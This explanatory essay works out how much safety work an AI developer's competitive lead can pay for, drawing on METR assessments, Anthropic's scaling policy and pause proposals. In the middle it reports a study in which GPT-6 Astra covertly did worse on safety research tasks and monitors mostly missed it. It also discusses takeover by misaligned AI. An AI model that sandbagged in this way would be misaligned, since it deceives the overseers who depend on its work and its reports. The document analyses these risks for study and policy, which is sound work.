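Outside evaluation is harder to speed up. METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic covered about 6 points of progress at the new pace, and would have covered about 3 at the old one. Anthropic kept working throughout, but a rule that made developers wait for such an assessment before continuing would delay twice as much progress as it would have a year earlier.

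### How much safety work a month buys

AI can speed up safety research as well, so a shorter lead doesn't necessarily buy less of it. If safety research goes h times as fast as before, and followers cover the gap q times as fast, the amount of safety work a lead buys, in months at the old pace, is

backward-looking lead × h / q

If followers move twice as fast, a six-month lead lasts three months. If safety research also doubles in speed, three months is enough for as much safety work as six months was before. If safety research doesn't speed up, the leader can do only half as much in that time, and if it speeds up fourfold, the leader can do twice as much.

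Some results suggest that h could be large. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that did alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

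The agents could measure all of these failures. An agent can try many methods and keep the one with the best score, which is also how AI speeds up capability research. It can't do this when nobody knows how to measure the problem, or when a model might behave well on the test and badly elsewhere.

AI does much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE*, also from August 2026, by showing models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a typical error of about five percentage points, so the best model did only a little better than chance. There is no sign that newer models are better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, from November, Sarah Wang reran the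 test and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

If people still have to choose the projects, h is large for work on a known problem but close to 1 for finding out which problems matter. A leader that pauses without knowing what to work on may therefore get little more from a month than it would have before AI could help.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and described them as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

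If a company relied on such a model for all its research and the same ratio held in general, h would be about five-eighths of q. A lead that allowed six months of safety work at equal speeds would then allow less than four. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and much safety research raises no such doubts. OpenAI says the model arguably should have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

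An open refusal also delays work less than a hidden drop in quality, since a researcher can give the task to someone else the same day. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the hidden drop. A leader could spend a month of its lead on such degraded help and believe the work was done.

The share of the faster research that goes into safety is unknown, even for Anthropic. METR planned to check how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

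### A tax that changes with capability

The safety work a leader needs may depend on how capable its AI is. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for avoiding an existential catastrophe to be low for the first AI systems about as smart as people, because such a system would struggle to build up power of its own. It could hide inside an AI company and steer the research, but the company would be looking for this and could shut it down.

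He also expects a fairly low tax for strongly superintelligent systems. By the time those are built, researchers and their AI assistants will have had a lot of practice aligning dangerous systems. They may have found designs that think safely by construction and need little oversight.

The peak comes in between, with mild to moderate superintelligence. These systems are dangerous, and the methods for aligning them are still immature. Automated capability research is also most likely to outpace automated safety research at this stage, because capability is easier to measure. The results on proposals and measurable failures fit this part of his argument, though they come from weaker models than the ones he has in mind.

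Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. One step in it is that strongly superintelligent systems will be good at philosophical questions, which he thinks safety work may require. A reader doubted this step, and put the chance that superintelligence has this skill without special effort at 30–40%, even if it does what its developers intend. If the skill does take special effort, the tax may stay high for longer.

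Faster progress makes the peak arrive earlier and pass more quickly. If the peak covers 14 ECI points, developers would take a year to get through it at the old pace and six months at twice that pace. Safety work that takes calendar time and has to happen during the peak must then fit into half the time, unless the leader slows down. AI might also make it easier for rivals to agree to accept the tax together, but Cotton-Barratt notes that this helps only if it happens before the peak.

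### When to spend the lead

If the tax has a peak, a leader should save some of its lead for that point. The AI 2040 roadmap, a rough draft plan for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead, recommends using most of the lead late. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI could, if aligned, take over both AI research and safety research. It then stops raising general capabilities and uses most of its remaining lead to make the AI trustworthy and good at safety work. Finally, it hands management of further development to the AI, which also needs some of the lead.

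The main argument for waiting is that a more capable AI speeds up safety research more, and is also closer to the systems that worry researchers. The plan stops at this level because people would have to understand and check the research of any more capable AI, which they could do only at their own speed. The plan also depends on the risk before the pause being fairly low, so that the company survives long enough to use its lead.

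Faster AI progress weakens the case for waiting to use a lead, because followers close the same gap in less time. If the gap stays at 7 points, a company that uses its lead at the old pace gets six months. If it waits until followers move five times as fast, it gets about five weeks. Waiting therefore yields more safety work only if AI speeds up safety research by more than it speeds up rivals, which in this case means more than fivefold. The gap could also grow if the leader's better models help it pull ahead, but a company can't count on that.

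Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That might leave very little time for a late pause. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that time is running out. But Anthropic redacted METR's details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

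The roadmap allows a company to pause earlier than planned if it might otherwise lose control of its AI. According to the roadmap, though, accepting some of that risk is probably safer overall, because it leaves more time to make the handover safe. A company with a long lead can pause early and still have enough time later, and an early slowdown has little downside when rivals depend on theft. The roadmap also predicts that real companies will do worse than its plan, by raising capabilities too quickly and handing over too late. Even if a company follows the plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result, because a lead of this size leaves so little time.

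A company that waits also has to notice when it has reached the right level. Anthropic's public report in August described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 changes the conversion of a six-month lead by only about a day, but it could decide whether the company acts on a commitment that takes effect at 2.

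METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in early November, judged that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. At 29 points a year, scores rise by about 9 points between those dates, which is more than the gap in the example. A company that took that long to recognise it had crossed its threshold could have used up the time it meant to spend there.

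Companies could avoid this problem by setting limits on capability instead of time. Kaplan explains that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A three-month pause allows only three months of safety work, however much is needed. Under a capability limit, the company waits until the work is done, and faster progress only brings it to the limit sooner.

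According to oaoage, Anthropic objects to a limit on loss because companies could change their loss figures by adjusting how they train or test their models. The limit could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

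## What the leads of 2026 could pay for

The conversions also work in reverse: a developer can start from its lead and work out the largest safety cost that fits. With a lead of L months, it can afford any one of these:

- a compute overhead of g^(L/12) − 1, if the compute available to it grows by a factor g each year
- a capability loss of r × L/12 points, if the frontier rises by r points a year
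- a full pause of L months
- a slowdown by a share s for L/s months

The table assumes that the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year and that followers keep improving at the leader's old pace. It also assumes that the developer makes up for a compute overhead either with new chips alone, which give fivefold growth a year, or with new chips and better algorithms, which together give 15-fold growth a year.

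| Lead | Largest compute overhead, chips alone | Largest compute overhead, chips and algorithms | Largest capability loss | Longest full pause | Longest 20% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14% | 25% | 1.2 points | 1 month | 5 months |
| 3 months | 50% | 97% | 3.5 points | 3 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 124% | 287% | 7.0 points | 6 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | 400% | 1,400% | 14.0 points | 12 months | 60 months |

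Each entry uses up the whole lead, so a developer that wants several measures has to divide the lead between them. Suppose it is six months ahead and adopts a 20% compute overhead that only new chips can offset (1.4 months), safety training that lowers its score by 2 points (1.7 months) and a review that delays training by a month. That leaves 1.9 months, enough for a 20% slowdown lasting nine and a half months.

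The same three measures take 4.1 months in total. In July 2026, Anthropic was four to five months ahead of Moonshot, so it had just enough lead time to take them if OpenAI accepted the same delay. If OpenAI hadn't, Anthropic would have ended up more than three months behind it.

A six-month pause and a 20% slowdown lasting 30 months use up the same lead, but they may not allow the same amount of safety work. The pause frees six months of the developer's whole research effort. If research speed varies with the square root of research input, a developer can slow down by 20% by giving up 36% of its input, which over 30 months frees nearly 11 months of its whole research effort. The slowdown frees more because the developer drops its least useful capability research first. But increasingly dangerous systems keep arriving during a slowdown, and few assumptions about rivals will hold for 30 months.

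### How wide the answer becomes

If every American company ahead of Moonshot adopted the same compute-heavy safety measure for training, they could use up to 176% more compute for each model, nearly triple the original amount, before Moonshot caught up. This assumes a lead of 4.5 months, 15-fold growth in effective compute and no reaction from Moonshot.

All three inputs are uncertain. The lead could be half as long if followers now cover the gap twice as fast, or twice as long if forward-looking leads are still double the backward-looking ones, as they were for GPT-5. Moonshot could speed up by a fifth of the American slowdown or slow down by half of it. Effective compute could grow fivefold a year if algorithms don't help, or 50-fold. The table changes one input at a time and then all three together.

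| Input | Low value | High value | Largest overhead at the low value | Largest overhead at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 2.25 months | 9 months | 66% | 662% |
| Share of the delay that the follower also bears | −20% | 50% | 133% | 662% |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 5× | 50× | 83% | 334% |
| All three | | | 29% | about 35,000% |

Varying the lead across its range changes the answer tenfold, compared with fivefold for the follower's response and fourfold for the growth rate. The choice of rival matters even more. If OpenAI refuses to take part, the relevant lead is Anthropic's 0.7 months by trend, and the largest overhead falls to 17%.

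The 35,000% figure is arithmetically correct but useless for planning, because it requires a long lead, a cooperative rival and very fast algorithmic progress at the same time, and fast progress tends to shorten leads. If every developer doubles its pace, effective compute grows 225-fold a year, the 4.5-month lead shrinks to 2.25 months, and the largest overhead is again 176%. If followers double their pace and the leaders can make up the overhead only with chips, the largest overhead falls to 35%. This case is plausible enough that a careful leader should plan for it.

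The growth rate doesn't affect how long a leader can pause. Depending on the other two inputs, the pause could last from under two months to 18 months. The upper end assumes that Moonshot slows down half as much as the American companies, which is unlikely during a short pause because Moonshot could keep learning from existing models. If Moonshot doesn't slow down, the longest pause is nine months.

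### Costs that overlap

A developer can also overestimate the time it loses by adding up delays that overlap. Suppose it has a 4.5-month lead and postpones training by six weeks to improve its security. During those six weeks, another team spends a month reviewing the alignment plan. The finished model scores 2 points lower than it would have without its safety training, a loss of 1.7 months of ordinary progress. By the average estimate from the Llama models, effective compute would take 1.8 months to grow enough to recover those points.

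The four delays are 1.4, 1.0, 1.7 and 1.8 months. The developer's actual delay is about 3.1 months, which leaves more than a month of its lead. Adding all four gives 5.9 months, more than the whole lead, but that overcounts the delay. The review takes place during the postponement, and the developer can either accept the weaker model or use more compute to restore it, not both.

It is easy to double-count pauses and slowdowns in the same way. If a developer pauses for three months of a year and works at 80% speed for the other nine, it loses 3 months to the pause and 1.8 to the slowdown, or 4.8 in total. Adding a three-month pause to a full year's slowdown would wrongly give 5.4 months. And if safety researchers use the chips that a pause leaves idle, their experiments cause no further delay, however much compute they need.

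### What six weeks cost Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead. It is also about twice Anthropic's measured lead over OpenAI in July.

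Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a far lower estimate of the effect. He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model of AI progress, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The two figures differ by a factor of 14 to 21, but they measure different things. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the six weeks and could use what they learned once training began, but customers may have to wait six weeks longer for the model. So the delay could use up six weeks of Anthropic's commercial lead but only a few days of its research lead.

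A shorter delay can take up more research time if it recurs. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. For that wait, the group's median estimates are a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work, with wide uncertainty.

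Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, while Lotz and Lifland describe it as a delay to pretraining. Anthropic also held back some releases until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and it limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Adding up the time lost to these steps would require knowing which of them overlapped.

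Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Six weeks is therefore a minimum, and the length of the delay depends on that progress rather than on a date, as it would under a capability limit.

### How much time safety needs

Amodei's estimates of the time needed have grown while measured leads have stayed short. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined that the United States was two years ahead of China and suggested spending perhaps six months of that lead on safety. In September 2026, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. In July 2026, a quarter of the lead, the share he suggested in 2025, would have been about five weeks.

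He values the time more now because researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, which left researchers little to study.

The note that accompanies *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* puts the lead needed at more than a year, for a different reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's researchers expected the first developers of human-level AI to discover problems that force them to redesign and retrain large parts of the system. Several repairs on Soares's list take many months each, such as making a system hard to trick or blackmail, or teaching it to phrase its more complex questions so that people can answer them. If each repair takes four months and they must be done one after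 another, three of them take a year.

Besides the year, the developer would need far more resources than its rivals, including unpublished ideas, and enough secrecy to keep its lead. It would also need to have spent the preceding years choosing methods that are relatively easy to align. The note predicts that without that preparation, failure is very likely with systems as opaque as those of the time.

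Several of the same people have since become more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, and they call for an aggressive policy response. On this view, a year's lead is useless unless researchers use it to understand much better how to align AI, and nobody knows how long that would take.

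Lifland also thinks the time required is far longer than any existing lead. He argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Lifland, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and others wrote as a recommendation, governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

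The net-lead relation gives the help from rivals that each of these delays would require. If a leader with a lead of L months needs a delay of D months, the follower has to bear at least 1 − L/D of the delay. The table uses the American lead of 4.5 months over Moonshot and again assumes that all the American companies ahead of Moonshot act together.

| Delay | Who suggests it | Share of the delay that the follower must also bear |
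|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Amodei in 2025, with a two-year lead | 25% |
| 12 months | The note to Soares's list, as a minimum | 63% |
| 24 months | Amodei in 2026, as the upper figure | 81% |
| 10 years | Greenblatt's Plan A | 96% |

Without an agreement, a follower that depends heavily on the leader might bear 25% of a delay, but almost certainly not 81% or 96%. Amodei partly accepts this, since his plan includes coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with China. He and Lifland disagree about how much safety a domestic slowdown could achieve before then, and they aim for different levels of safety. Greatly reducing a large risk may take much less time than making it very small, although Amodei believes careful choices can achieve both.

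### When a year is not enough

The longest lead that the AI 2040 roadmap covers, 12 months, would allow a full year's pause, according to the first table. AI 2040 still describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome.

The company can't spend the whole lead on a pause either. After it hands development to its AI, the AI has to either design safe successors while staying ahead of less careful competitors or find a way to stop those competitors. If that takes a third of the lead, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 12-month lead leaves eight months for a pause and a 4.5-month lead leaves three.

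The paper therefore recommends that the company use some of its AI's work to gain more time. AI could help design ways to verify an international agreement, or demonstrate dangers clearly enough that governments act. If this succeeds, the company no longer has to fit all its safety work into its own lead. Effort that brings about even a modest agreement may therefore be worth more than the same effort spent directly on alignment.

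The roadmap also describes a company that stops improving its AI, lets rivals overtake it and devotes everything to safety. The size of its lead would no longer limit its safety work. It could offer its methods to whoever finishes first, and its sacrifice would show governments that it takes the danger seriously. But competitors might not use the methods, and according to the roadmap, company leaders are very unlikely to agree to this.

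### Reasons to expect a lower cost

Some people expect adequate precautions to use up much less lead time, and published measurements partly support them. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers may add only about a quarter of a percent to the compute for serving users, and the best recent safety training barely changed benchmark scores. Even a one-month lead is many times longer than the delay that effects this small would cause.

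Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on how people build it, and that well-chosen methods and safeguards can make those risks very small. He adds that carefully built AI is likely to be one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. If so, some of the leader's work would also protect people from its rivals' systems, and losing first place would matter less.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. The two men could therefore agree on how much lead time each current measure uses and still disagree about the total, because Mowshowitz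 thinks more measures are needed.

*Success without dignity* argues that people have a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. This is a reason to doubt that a short lead means certain failure. But it doesn't justify planning on little extra effort, since a nontrivial chance of success can leave a large chance of disaster, and the essay warns readers not to relax.

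The size of the tax also affects how much the lead matters. According to the roadmap, if the tax is small enough, the leader can give its alignment methods to competitors and they will use them. If the tax stays large, competitors in a hurry will refuse the methods, and a leader that uses them may fall behind. A long lead is therefore most valuable when the tax is too large for rivals to adopt the necessary measures voluntarily but small enough for the leader to finish them in time.

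### Anthropic's commitment to delay while it leads

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a commitment that depends on having a lead. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The commitment, in Appendix A, applies only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too.

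Anthropic then has to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment as needed to make that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Appendix A doesn't define "significant" or give a number of months.

The possible delay depends heavily on the missing threshold for a significant lead. If Anthropic regards only leads above three months as significant, it would delay for up to three months with a six-month lead and up to nine with a 12-month lead, but not at all with a lead of three months or less. With a one-month threshold, it would delay for up to five months with a six-month lead and up to 11 with a 12-month lead.

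The commitment also depends on when someone else will develop such a model, so it calls for a forward-looking lead over every competitor. In July, OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic in released models, and neither company could see everything the other was developing, so Anthropic would have struggled to find clear evidence that nobody else was close. Appendix A acknowledges that the company will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

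Anthropic may already meet the condition about its own models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include AI's help with research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, and the commitment applies even if a developer is only about to build such a model.

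The timing makes the missing number more important. Anthropic's commitment starts to apply at about the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress, and that doubling may have halved the time a lead lasts. A lead that was clearly significant when Anthropic wrote the policy might no longer be significant when the policy requires a delay.

Anthropic made the commitment conditional because, if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This reasoning closely matches the condition D < L. Appendix A also commits Anthropic to delay in one case where it has no lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it does at least as well. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind,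 but it may choose to. The November delay was a voluntary step of this kind.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, published by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. Since February 2026, it has started from weaker requirements and will strengthen them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the old commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their own policies in response.

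They still came to view the change fairly positively. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old policy, which contained an escape clause anyway. They prefer an honest condition to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

The new commitment has a similar weakness, because Anthropic judges its own lead and can avoid a delay by concluding that a competitor is close. Since companies in this field hide their best models, an honest company could easily reach that conclusion too, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was being cautious about the evidence or was reluctant to stop. The commitment would be much easier to check if Anthropic published the size of the lead in months that would require a delay, and how it measures that lead.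 Rivals would then also know exactly how close they need to be to make Anthropic resume.

### Developers that don't treat a lead as a budget

All these calculations assume the leader wants to use its lead for safety. Shlegeris describes such a company as a rushed but reasonable developer, which takes the risk from its own AI seriously but has little time because of its competitors. It chooses the measures that reduce risk most per month of delay, and stops when it has no time for more. If its lead grows from four months to six, it can spend two more months on precautions. If researchers halve the delay from one measure, it uses the time saved for another.

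Shlegeris contrasts this company with a developer that acts on safety mainly because of outside pressure. If a two-week pause satisfies regulators and the public, the developer pauses for two weeks, whether its lead is one month or 12. It doesn't do more safety work when its lead is longer, or use time saved on one precaution for another. Measures that take less time can still help, because the developer will resist them less, but the first table can't be used to predict what it will do.

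Real companies show signs of both. OpenAI paused after public incidents. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay, which fits a reasonable developer better, but he announced the delay while calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that outside circumstances sometimes force its choice in ways that aren't obvious.

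To put pressure on other companies, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He says the approach also works for a company in second place, though less powerfully, so a leader that gives up too much of its lead would still have some influence.

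This kind of pressure favors practices that job candidates can see and admire. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. The pressure would also do little for precautions that outsiders never hear about, such as abandoning an efficient but risky training method. A company that responds only to pressure has no reason to give up any of its lead for one.
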